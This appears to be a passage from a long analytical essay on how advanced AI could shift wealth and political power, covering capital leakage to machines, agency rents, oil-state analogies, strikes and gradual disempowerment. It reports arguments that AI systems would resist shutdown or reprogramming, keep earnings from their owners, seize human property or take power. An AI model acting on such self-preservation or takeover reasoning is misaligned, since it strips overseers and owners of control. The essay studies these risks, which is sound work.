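A company has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram an AI system whose goals only partly match its own. If the goals overlap by 40%, a replacement with an overlap of 80% would be much more valuable to the company. The system has a strong incentive to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it is switched off or given new ones. Each side expects the other to act against it, so each does best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would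 be better off at peace but neither can trust the other to keep it.

Threatening AI systems with punishment would add little deterrence, they argue, because the systems already expect the company to switch them off. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it forever and any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense.

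Trade benefits both people and AI systems. People could, for example, provide computing power that AI systems use for their own goals, in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more deals would give both sides a reason not to fight. Suppose a successful surprise attack would be worth 50 units to either side, while trade is worth 5 units a year to each. A side that expects more than ten years of trade gains more by keeping the peace, as long as it doesn't expect the other to attack.

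This argument is weakest in an economy run mostly by machines. If trade with people were worth only half a unit a year to the machines, they would need more than a hundred years of peace to gain as much as they would from the attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could have something to offer for much longer than many expect, partly because of comparative advantage. But in the economy with 466 machines, human labour brings in less than 1% of income. Most of what people can offer there is land and other property, which an attacker could take.

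Critics worry about what machines would do with their rights. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns of "corporations without humans" that lobby politicians and sue people and could become the most successful companies in the world. Brakel adds that a company could set up a legally separate AI to make its riskiest decisions, then let the AI go bankrupt if they went wrong. He also notes that an AI system, unlike any existing kind of legal person, could be copied into millions of near-identical versions overnight.

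Copying would also keep machine pay low, which creates a problem for Salib and Goldstein. If competition held every machine's pay to the cost of its upkeep, giving machines the right to their earnings would leave people with no less money to spend. But the machines would have no computing power to spare for their own goals, and would gain little from peace beyond being able to keep running. Trade would give them a stronger reason to cooperate only if they earned more than their upkeep, and they could also use the extra money to buy land, companies and political influence.

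## Whether human owners would keep their share

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that investment income could make most people much better off even if wages collapsed. Some people go further and expect humanity to stay in charge because it would own the machines. To stay in charge that way, people would have to keep a large share of the world's capital as well as a good income, and a share can shrink for decades even while its owners get richer every year.

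### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people would lose their share even if the shift to a machine-run economy were peaceful and the law protected their property throughout. He compares them to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in almost every society, controlled its politics and lived on rent. Within one or two centuries, aristocrats had become a minor force at best, in many countries without any violence, even though the huge investments needed for factories, canals and railways should have favored people who already had capital.

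One reason was that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Farmland gave steady, fairly predictable returns. Factories were riskier but could earn far more, and their owners could use the profits to build more of them. Industrialists who started with very little soon overtook landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and the people who own most capital now won't necessarily own most of it later.

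Aristocrats would have found it hard to keep their share of wealth by selling or mortgaging their land and buying a little of everything, as an index fund does today. Most of the growth took place in a few new industries and in firms that had only just started. Many of these firms needed little outside money, because profits from the first factory paid for the second, so outsiders had few chances to buy in. Even now, it is impossible to invest in every new company in Silicon Valley.

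Dwarkesh Patel gave a similar explanation of why the Rockefellers don't own everything. He suggested that the heirs would be trillionaires by now if they had been able to invest in the whole economy. He thinks index funds made this possible until about five years ago, when the biggest gains moved to private companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025).

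Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists as much as they charged farmers. Landowners knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant produced beyond a bare living. But an industrialist knew much better than the landowner what a factory would earn on a particular site. Capable industrialists were also rare, while many landowners competed to rent to them. Millidge expects human investors to have the same trouble with AI systems. Unless investors knew exactly what each system could earn with their money, the system would keep some of the gains, which it could invest to build up its own capital.

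This comparison treats machines as the industrialists, who owned their factories. In the basic version of the machine economy, however, an AI system that builds a successful company is somebody's property, and so is the company. If landowners had owned the industrialists, the new fortunes of the nineteenth century would have gone to landowners. Trammell and Patel therefore draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same mechanism. In their view, founders and early employees now receive much of the wealth that new firms create, which prevents old fortunes from taking over, but this will stop once entrepreneurs are "pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

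Millidge's analogy is convincing if machines can keep what they earn, either because the law allows it or because nobody can stop them. He concedes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act independently of people, but he expects such systems to appear eventually through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy.

Some aristocrats also kept their wealth because growth needed what they owned. The Grosvenor family's fields outside London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still one of the richest in Britain. Owners of land and minerals might do equally well in a machine economy, though perhaps only after a long time. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, and expect that share to approach 100% only once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

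### How quickly leakage adds up

Leakage is the part of the returns on human-owned capital that machines end up owning. Millidge argues that even 1% would be too much, because machines would invest what they gained, and people's share would fall geometrically. He is right that people's share would fall, but the speed depends heavily on the leakage rate.

Suppose that people own all capital at first, that all capital earns the same yearly return r, and that people and machines reinvest everything. A fraction ε of the returns on human-owned capital leaks to machines. Human capital then grows at a rate of (1−ε)r, while total capital grows at r, because leaked money changes hands without disappearing. By the time total capital has grown by a factor of G, human capital has grown by a factor of G^(1−ε), so

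human share = G^(1−ε) / G = G^(−ε)

| Leakage | Growth in total capital that halves the human share | Human share after thousandfold growth | Human capital after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^30-fold | 93% | 933 times the original |
| 10% | 1,024-fold | 50% | 501 times |
| 50% | fourfold | 3% | 32 times |

At 1% leakage, total capital has to double a hundred times before people's share falls by half. That would take a century if capital doubled every year, and more than 2,300 years if it grew by 3% a year. At 50% leakage, two doublings are enough.

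Millidge thinks that established owners today probably receive less than half of the value that growth creates. His estimate describes turnover among people. When a new company displaces an old one, the money goes from one group of human shareholders to another, and humanity's share stays at 100%. If machines received everything that established owners don't, people would soon own very little, but the estimate gives us very little idea of how much machines would receive.

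Even at the highest rate in the table, people end up 32 times richer. Millidge also expects people to live much better than they do now, and compares them to the descendants of aristocrats, who have far less power than their ancestors but much better medicine.

### Spending, patience and taxes

The formula assumes that people never spend any of their returns, so it overstates their share. If they consume a fraction c of their returns, their capital grows at only (1−ε−c)r. This hardly affects their share while they own nearly everything, because there is very little machine capital to outgrow theirs. Later, consumption reduces their share much as extra leakage would. With a return of 10% a year and 1% leakage, people's share would take almost 700 years to fall by half if they consumed nothing. If they consumed half of their returns and machines still reinvested everything, it would take about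 77 years, and total capital would have grown only 89-fold.

Patient machines could overtake people without any leakage if they had some property to begin with. Suppose they started with 1% of all capital and reinvested all their returns, while people consumed half of theirs. At the same 10% return, machines would own half of everything after about 92 years. Not every machine would have to be patient, because those that reinvested the most would come to own the most. Patel compares this to evolution, in which whatever grows fastest becomes common. But machines that earn only their upkeep, like the 466 in the earlier example, have nothing to reinvest.

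A tax could stop the decline as well as slow it. Suppose a government takes a fraction τ of the returns on machine-owned capital and gives the money to people, who invest all of it. If people also reinvest all their own returns, their share settles where the tax brings in as much as leakage takes away:

human share = τ / (τ + ε)

With a 10% tax, people would keep 91% of capital if leakage were 1%, and half if it were 10%. But if they consumed half the returns on their own capital, their share at 1% leakage would settle at about 20%, even if they invested all the tax money. This gives some support to Davidson's idea of requiring people to invest what they receive from taxes on AI.

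Owners of capital, human or machine, could avoid such a tax by building their next factory somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine two countries with equal capital. One raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital after about a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes a year at most. Full automation would make moving easier, since robot factories don't need to be near skilled workers. The tax would therefore require many countries to cooperate, and Trammell and Patel have only a faint hope that AI will make this easier by catching cheats more quickly.

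### Agency rents

Leakage could begin with what owners have to pay for good work. When one party does a job for another, economists call the first the agent and the second the principal. A principal who can't see how well the agent is working has to make success worth the agent's while. The agency rent is what the agent gains from this beyond the cost of doing the work.

For example, suppose an AI system that owns some computing power runs a project worth 100 units to a human investor if it succeeds. The project succeeds 90% of the time if the system puts in computing power worth 4 units, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The investor can see only whether the project succeeded, and can't fine the system if it failed. A bonus b for success makes it worthwhile for the system to do the work properly if

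0.9b − 4 ≥ 0.5b

The bonus therefore has to be at least 10. With a bonus of 10, the system receives 9 units on average for work that costs it 4, so its rent is 5. If the project would succeed 70% of the time without the computing power, success would be weaker evidence of good work, so the bonus would have to be 20 and the rent would be 14.

These rents are about 6% and 16% of what the project earns after costs. If they were typical of the whole economy and machines reinvested them, people's share of capital would halve after about 17 doublings at 6% and about six at 16%.

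Economists have no general estimate of how large the rents would be. Tom Davidson and a co-author looked for one when they reviewed economists' models in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* The models suggest that rents rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and fall when agents compete. AI could push rents in either direction, since advanced systems would do work that people struggle to follow, but would also be much easier to copy than skilled workers, which could increase competition.

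Copying might help less than expected. In the example, a copy that accepted a bonus below 10 would do better by keeping its computing power, so the investor couldn't trust it to do the work. Competition would reduce the rent only if copies could pay the investor in advance for the job, or if some systems were easier to monitor than others. Training might be a better solution, because a system that does good work by default needs no bonus.

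In a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems gradually gain influence at people's expense. Robin Hanson thought the literature counted against this scenario because he took it to imply enormous agency rents, which economists' models don't predict. Christiano told Davidson and his co-author that ordinary rents would be enough. He said AI systems would collectively become rich and people would probably be richer too, as Americans are because of China's growth, but people would have a smaller fraction of the influence over the future. The leakage formula supports Christiano, since modest leakage can eventually leave people with a small share of a much larger total.

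The models are a poor guide to machines that are more capable than their owners. Davidson and his co-author found only two papers in which the principal is worse at reasoning than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, and that somebody can enforce the contract. This literature is compatible with a rate of 1%, which would leave people with nearly everything for centuries, and with a rate of 50%, which would leave them with very little after a few doublings.

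### Shareholders and managers

People could also keep all their shares but lose control of the companies. Millidge argues that managers already have far more control than investors, in law as well as in practice. Managers work on one company full time, while an investor with an index fund owns a tiny part of thousands.

Someone with $1,000 in a company would gain $50 if closer supervision raised its value by 5%. Finding out what the managers were doing wrong could take weeks, and every other shareholder would benefit without doing anything. Most shareholders therefore leave the work to others. Most of what they know comes from reports that the managers write. If they're unhappy, they can sell, but the buyer has the same problem. They can vote to replace the managers, but in a machine economy the replacements would be other AI systems, possibly almost identical to the old ones.

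Millidge thinks ownership mostly protects investors from the worst abuses. He expects AI managers to be faster and better informed than their investors, and to run companies in new industries that few people understand. People could therefore lose effective control long before their share of capital fell much.

AI could also make supervision cheaper. A pension fund that can't afford to pay people to read every contract a company signs could have an AI system do it. This would help ordinary shareholders a lot, if the fund could trust the system's reports.

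Large shareholders have much less trouble controlling a company. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg could order Meta to pay out its wealth as dividends, but has it build data centres instead. He controls the company's votes, so a manager who ignored him would probably be fired. More concentrated ownership is likely to give owners more effective control, but it leaves fewer people with any control.

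### A few very rich families

Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become extremely concentrated. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital used to lower returns and raise wages. Under full automation, they argue, this would stop, and the concentration of wealth would no longer correct itself.

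Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Once nearly all income comes from capital, income will be about as unequal as the ownership of productive capital. Houses make up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income Gini could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

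Differences in saving would then widen the gap indefinitely. Suppose two families start with the same fortune and earn 10% a year. If one reinvests 90% of its returns and the other reinvests half, the first will be about 42 times as rich after a century. Rich families can also buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. Eventually, nearly everything would belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, and took enough risk to grow quickly without going bankrupt.

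Great fortunes haven't taken over the economy, partly because heirs spent them or foundations gave them away. Alex Imas told Patel that rich people usually want to be admired, and have tended to build libraries rather than accumulate forever. Trammell replied that there have always been exceptions, and that a few would be enough to take over the economy if nothing broke up their fortunes. Longer lives would help keep those fortunes intact, as would trusts that prevent heirs from spending their inheritance quickly.

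Such trusts could also make human ownership close to meaningless. Suppose an AI system managed a family's trust under instructions to reinvest nearly everything forever, and the founder had died. The trust would count as human wealth, but no living person could decide what to do with it.

In Trammell and Patel's scenario, humans could own all capital while most individuals owned almost none. Machines wouldn't dominate people by owning property, but most people wouldn't have any control as owners either. They would depend on redistribution, and therefore on whatever political power they still had.

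### Whether property rights would survive

Trammell and Patel say their essay describes what follows if Piketty's model becomes true, not everything AI might change. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that their conclusion obviously follows from their assumptions, but that several of these are implicit and hard to believe. Examples are the assumptions that people continue to hold most capital and that everyone respects private property forever, even when one person owns a galaxy. If AI systems can own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it, because the best investors would be AI systems.

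Others doubt that human property would last at all. Mowshowitz quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal title against a superintelligence to waving a card marked "I OWN YOU" at the sea. The analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey the property laws of 2025.

Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, explains that those laws depend on state power. A property right is often just a row in a database that a government or company runs. It has force because the state can identify violators and is able and willing to punish them. Economists who assume that property is secure are therefore making an assumption about who holds power. Kulveit cites Trammell's work as an example.

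Kulveit adds that if an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, there is only a 0.6% chance that all ten are right. That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and these probably aren't. For example, a government that people still controlled would be more likely to protect their property and also more likely to stop machines from accumulating property of their own.

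One commenter objected that Kulveit gave no clear example of a model whose conclusions fail for the reasons he lists, and that forecasts of very fast growth or a falling labour share seem to hold despite those reasons. This is a reasonable defence of those forecasts, but not of Trammell and Patel's, which is about who will own the capital. In his reply, Kulveit put the chance that Trammell and Patel's central assumptions hold at about 1 in 100. He had already commented on their essay that he expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

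Property could also lose its importance without anyone seizing it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers superintelligences that rule like benevolent gods and level out human inequalities, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. The essay offers little hope of this, because AI companies would have to let their systems act on their own moral judgment. If it did happen, people could live very well without being in charge, whether as owners or otherwise.

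Guive Assadi makes the best case that humans would keep their property. He wants the law to let AI systems own property too. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal, but they expect machines to keep the peace partly so that they can trade for human labour. Assadi told Daniel Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that his argument works even if people only live on their investments. Machines that owned property would need secure capital markets, and taking people's property might damage those markets for everyone.

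Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, also points to how persistent property has been. The Nordic social democratic parties were originally Marxist and wanted to abolish private property, but gave up the idea before they came to power. This is good evidence that advanced economies need some system of property, but weaker evidence that any particular group will keep what it has. Henry VIII took the land of England's monasteries in the 1530s and sold much of it, and the buyers were generally able to keep it. Mowshowitz likewise expects AI systems to respect each other's property while taking ours.

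Whether Assadi's deterrent works would depend on how easily machines could single out human property. If people and machines held shares in the same companies through the same funds, seizing only the human part would be difficult, and machine investors might reasonably fear for their own shares. A clear legal line between human and machine owners would make it easier to reassure machine investors that their property was safe. The disclosure of human owners that Arbel and colleagues propose would also show anyone who wanted to take human property where to find it.

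## How work and income give people political power

Human owners can keep their property only while a government protects it, so they need some influence over the government, which voting gives them. Governments and firms have also served people because they needed people's money, work and obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need may have done more than elections to keep institutions serving people, and that machines could end it even if none of them seeks power.

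As the share of income paid as wages shrinks, people may lose political influence along with their pay. Firms follow their customers' spending, states depend on taxpayers, strikes can stop production, and rulers need soldiers and officials who are willing to obey. Income from ownership could make up for some of these losses much better than for others.

### Customers

Consumer spending is about 70% of US gross domestic product, and most people earn the money they spend by working. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a system in which humans produce goods and services for other humans. If wages fell to a few percent of income and nothing replaced them, firms would have little reason to make what ordinary people want.

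Income from ownership can replace wages almost perfectly here, because a baker doesn't care whether a customer's money came from a salary or a dividend. In the earlier 100-unit economy, machines do nearly all the work, but the people who own everything and consume 70 units still decide what those 70 units are.

The main change is in which people have this influence. A person can sell at most twenty-four hours of work a day but can own any number of shares. If the richest 1% did 90% of the spending, they could turn farmland into private airfields because nobody else could outbid them for it. A boycott by the other 99% would cost firms at most a tenth of their combined sales.

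### Taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their subjects because they needed them to pay taxes and serve in the military. They also think that the need for an educated workforce helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, because it pushed autocratic governments to invest in schools and the rule of law.

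Taxes on work are the largest source of government revenue, and they would shrink with the wage share. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work falls when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour receives 60% of income, the maximum is 46% of gross domestic product. If labour receives 5%, the maximum is 4.9%. Governments of rich countries typically collect about a third of gross domestic product in taxes, so in the second case nearly all of that revenue would have to come from other sources.

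A government could tax machines or their owners instead, and there would be plenty of money to tax. But it would need the owners' cooperation much less than it needs workers' cooperation today. Workers can respond to bad treatment by working less, emigrating or hiding their earnings, whereas a data centre keeps running if the government seizes it, provided its systems still work for the new owner. Large owners would have some leverage because they could build their next factory abroad, but a pensioner with a few shares wouldn't.

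Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI companies bill for. With a 10% tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to use by final customers, and the revenue would go to the country where people used the AI, even if the computers were elsewhere.

A tax on people's spending would preserve the state's need for prosperous citizens only if their income came from somewhere other than the state. A government that pays someone $100 and taxes back $10 is $90 worse off, so it would need some other reason to keep paying.

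### What oil money does to democracy

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual example is a country with a lot of oil. In theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, pay off important supporters and ignore everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from states funded mainly by taxes on AI, as do Irwin and colleagues.

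The evidence that oil harms democracy is less clear than this comparison suggests. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such effect. Much of the earlier research compared countries with each other over a few decades, so other differences between them might explain why the oil producers were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time. In the version published in 2011, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight of them and improve in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

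Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the study's statistical models on the same data, covering 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They had two reasons to expect a change. Before 1918, no country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, and only four did in 1949, so there was very little oil to study for most of the two centuries. Foreign companies also took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

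Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the difference was fivefold. They also faulted Haber and Menaldo's analysis of the 53 countries for not comparing oil producers with countries without oil. The producers became slightly more democratic, but the countries without oil improved much more over the same period.

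Other work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. Lall, who used statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, also found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative association worldwide, though it varied a lot between regions.

The effect is not very large. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by between 1 and 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they assume the change began. They estimate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984, and many other things determine whether a dictatorship falls.

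Oil also seems to do more to keep dictators in power than to destroy democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted averages of similar countries that hadn't. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but not where it was already strong. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one.

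The change in the 1970s may be the most useful part of this evidence for thinking about machines. Countries had oil before and after, but afterward governments received much more of the money. This suggests that machine income would harm democracy less if it went to many private owners than if it went to the state, although the period before 1970 is a weak guide because so few countries had much oil. The change also suggests a drawback to taxing machines heavily and giving people the money, since a government that did this would finance itself more like an oil state.

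An established democracy might well survive that, as Norway's did. But every oil state has still needed many people to work. Norway's government needed Norwegians to teach, police the streets and work on the oil platforms, and even the Gulf monarchies needed millions of foreign workers.

### Workers who could stop the coal

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist, argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that the kind of fuel a country used affected how much power its workers had. In the late nineteenth century, industrial countries got nearly all their energy from coal, which passed through a few mines, railways and docks. Miners worked underground with little supervision and could cut off the supply. In the United States between 1881 and 1905, they went on strike at about three times the average rate for workers in major industries. Mitchell credits the threat of such strikes with helping workers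 win the vote, the right to form unions and social insurance.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Companies first built oil pipelines in Pennsylvania in the 1860s, partly to avoid paying the men who carried barrels by wagon. Tankers could change course if dockers in one port went on strike. Mitchell thinks the move from coal to oil therefore weakened the workers who had done most to win democratic rights.

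His account explains how leverage worked, but it doesn't prove that coal caused democracy. Workers have sometimes stopped oil too. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers shut down most of their country's production and helped bring down the Shah. Coal miners have also lost important strikes, as British miners did in 1926 and 1985. Strikers' leverage depends on how long the rest of the economy can do without them.

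Broader evidence suggests that industrial workers helped bring about democracy. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups were most prominent in opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. Countries were more likely to become democratic after movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes, and the relationship was stronger for industrial workers. Part of the relationship may arise because workers joined movements that already looked likely to win.

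The conditions needed to win democracy may differ from those needed to keep it. Manufacturing now provides less than a tenth of US jobs, and the country still holds elections. But the people who left the factories found other work that somebody needed, and displaced workers wouldn't find such work under near-full automation.

A strike in the machine economy would achieve very little. In the earlier example with 60 machines, where people and machines are perfect substitutes, output would fall by about 5% if every human worker stopped working. With 466 machines, it would fall by 0.7%.

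The wage share is a poor guide to this kind of leverage, because a wage reflects the value of what one more worker adds, while the leverage of a strike depends on what happens when all the workers stop. Coal miners received a small part of national income, but a long strike could stop trains and steelworks. In Trammell's example where people earn 99% of income from human-intrinsic goods, a general strike would close the concert halls while the power stations kept running.

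Karl Marx thought that owners deliberately used machines to weaken strikers. In *Capital* (1867), he wrote that one could fill a history with inventions made since 1830 to give owners weapons against workers' revolts. One of his examples was James Nasmyth, an engineer and factory owner who introduced self-acting machine tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth told a government commission that he had cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and that his profits had risen considerably. The power his workers lost went to Nasmyth rather than to the machines.

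Owners can threaten to withhold investment, much as workers can threaten to strike. Governments take this threat seriously when it comes from a large company, but it gives an ordinary shareholder little power. Millions of pensioners could make the threat together through their pension funds, but only if they still effectively controlled those funds.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even a dictator needs people to guard prisons, collect taxes and fire on crowds. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this dependence restrains rulers in two ways. A government can't badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse an order or carry it out half-heartedly.

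In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or drive out an occupier. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, while violent ones succeeded 26% of the time. One reason they give is that large peaceful movements are better at persuading soldiers and police to change sides, partly because soldiers and police may have friends and relatives among the protesters.

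Robot police would have no relatives among the protesters. They would refuse an order to shoot only if their designers had built them to refuse, or if they had goals of their own, which would create other problems. AI could also help a government find the organisers of a protest before the protest began.

Income from ownership is almost useless as a replacement for soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Very rich people could buy guards, but nobody can use dividends to make a robot disobey the government. The nearest substitute would be to build machines that refuse illegal orders and let courts and opposition parties check that they do. This could work better than relying on soldiers' consciences, which have often failed. But people would have to arrange it while they still had enough influence to insist on it.

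### The vote without the leverage

Arbel and colleagues are less worried, because people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists consumer choice, strikes, reputational pressure and litigation as people's checks on firms. For the state, it lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone because they reject the law. Most of these checks on the state seem to have little to do with income, and none requires a person to have a job or own anything.

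Retired people have political influence without working. They can't strike, and many live mainly on a state pension, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut it because retired people vote in large numbers and democratic institutions turn votes into laws.

Votes and protests also depend on the cooperation of many other people. An election removes a government because officials count the votes honestly, and because soldiers and police stop obeying ministers who have lost. Civil disobedience works partly because somebody has to carry the protesters away. If machines did all of this, the power of the vote would depend on whether they followed the election result or the losing minister. A law could require them to follow the result, and they might reliably comply. People would then keep effective control of the government even if they earned hardly any wages.

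### How losses could spread

*Gradual Disempowerment* considers all of these losses together. Kulveit and colleagues divide society into the economy, the state and culture, which includes beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. They argue that each has stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because it needed human participation. For instance, the damage a harmful ideology could do was limited in the past, because one that ruined its followers eventually had nobody left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even after it had ruined its human followers.

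Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can spread harm to each other as easily as they can correct each other. People usually expect correction, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence both public policy and public attitudes. An AI company that grew rich by replacing workers could similarly lobby for laws that helped it replace more of them, and pay for media that made this seem desirable.

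Attempts to fix one system can also put more strain on another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. For example, they object to relying on taxes because taxes would restore people's incomes but give the government economic leverage over people who used to have some leverage over it.

Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't reinforce each other to people's benefit, since they start out serving people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the falling need for people puts pressure on all three at once. This makes a decline more likely but doesn't establish how far it would go. Suppose people lose 10% of their economic influence for some outside reason, and each economic loss causes a political loss half as large, which in turn causes an economic loss half as large as the political one. The total economic loss would level off at about 13%. The losses would continue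 indefinitely only if each were at least as large as the one before. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate these sizes, so their argument gives a reason to worry about a complete loss of influence without showing that one is likely.

A fall in the wage share starts this process, but the size of the fall doesn't measure how far the process has gone. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, wages fall towards zero as a share of income while people live well on investments or state payments, and AI systems make more and more decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities such as food and energy, even though the economy is booming. The wage share could be 2% in either case, or in a country where people were still fully in charge.

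Kulveit and colleagues therefore also suggest measuring AI's share of gross domestic product separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. These figures would be better evidence than the wage share of who has effective control, although an unsupervised system may still be doing exactly what its owner wants.

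*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for calling the result permanent. People must have lost their practical ability to challenge decisions and change how society uses AI, with no realistic way of getting it back. Automation alone doesn't meet this test. If machines ran everything in a country but people could still vote to stop them, and the machines would actually stop, the country would be very dependent on machines but not permanently disempowered.

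### Power in a few hands

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they didn't need. But he thinks power would pass to other people. If AI systems do what they are told, the people who give the orders will gain power, and that might be a few dozen people at the top of the leading governments and AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how this group would then lose control, because they would have honest AI advisers to warn them and few enough rivals to make a deal with. He guesses that a future in which every human loses power, even though AI alignment has been solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

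Kulveit replied that it matters whom the systems obey. If the US government's systems served the government as an institution, the officials nominally in charge might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't notice what was happening and change the systems' goals.

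Another of the paper's authors answered that leaders might notice and go along with it anyway. A leader could accept a deal that gave them a hundred years of wealth and power before an AI took over and did as it pleased. Leaders who refused such deals might lose to those who accepted. This is possible, but a ruler who expected to live for many centuries, as Davidson thinks people might, would have good reason to refuse.

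A commenter objected to Kulveit's comparison with the British monarchy, because the kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. The later kings who gave up power peacefully knew what had happened to those who hadn't. On this view, people with formal power usually keep it until somebody can threaten them, so machines would need to be able to threaten those people to take power from them.

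Culture could be the exception, because ideas can influence powerful people without force. Kulveit says that anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money affect what Elon Musk thinks. AI systems that earned nothing might influence owners and ministers in the same way. Davidson replied that humans would own the systems that produced the content. His answer is reasonable if the owners choose the message, but less so if they only ask for whatever attracts the most attention.

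Davidson also tried to construct the strongest case for everyone losing power. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI systems that direct more than 99% of the value they create towards their own goals and return the rest to their users. People gradually come to believe that this is fine, and avoid AI systems that tell them otherwise. He found the story coherent but unlikely. Although the systems don't seize anything by force, they don't serve their owners, so the story isn't an example of obedient machines disempowering everyone.

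If machines obey humans, the loss of work and income could still leave most people powerless, but the rulers would be a small group of humans who used machines to dominate the rest.

### Rule by the owners

Richard Freeman, the Harvard economist behind the thought experiment about a replacement robot, predicts much the same result. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, he fears a new feudalism in which a few billionaires would have power over governments as well as markets. He notes that labour's share of national income fell in 26 of 30 rich countries between 1990 and 2009. Like Marx, he thinks a machine's effect on workers depends on who owns it.

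Unlike Marx, who wanted to abolish private ownership of factories, Freeman wants workers to have more of it. He doubts that unions are strong enough to win workers a larger share, or that governments will redistribute enough. He prefers employee ownership, as at the British retailer John Lewis and the Spanish cooperative group Mondragon. This is sensible while firms still have employees, but under near-full automation hardly anyone would get shares through a job. People would need to have acquired them earlier or to receive them another way, such as through a national investment fund.

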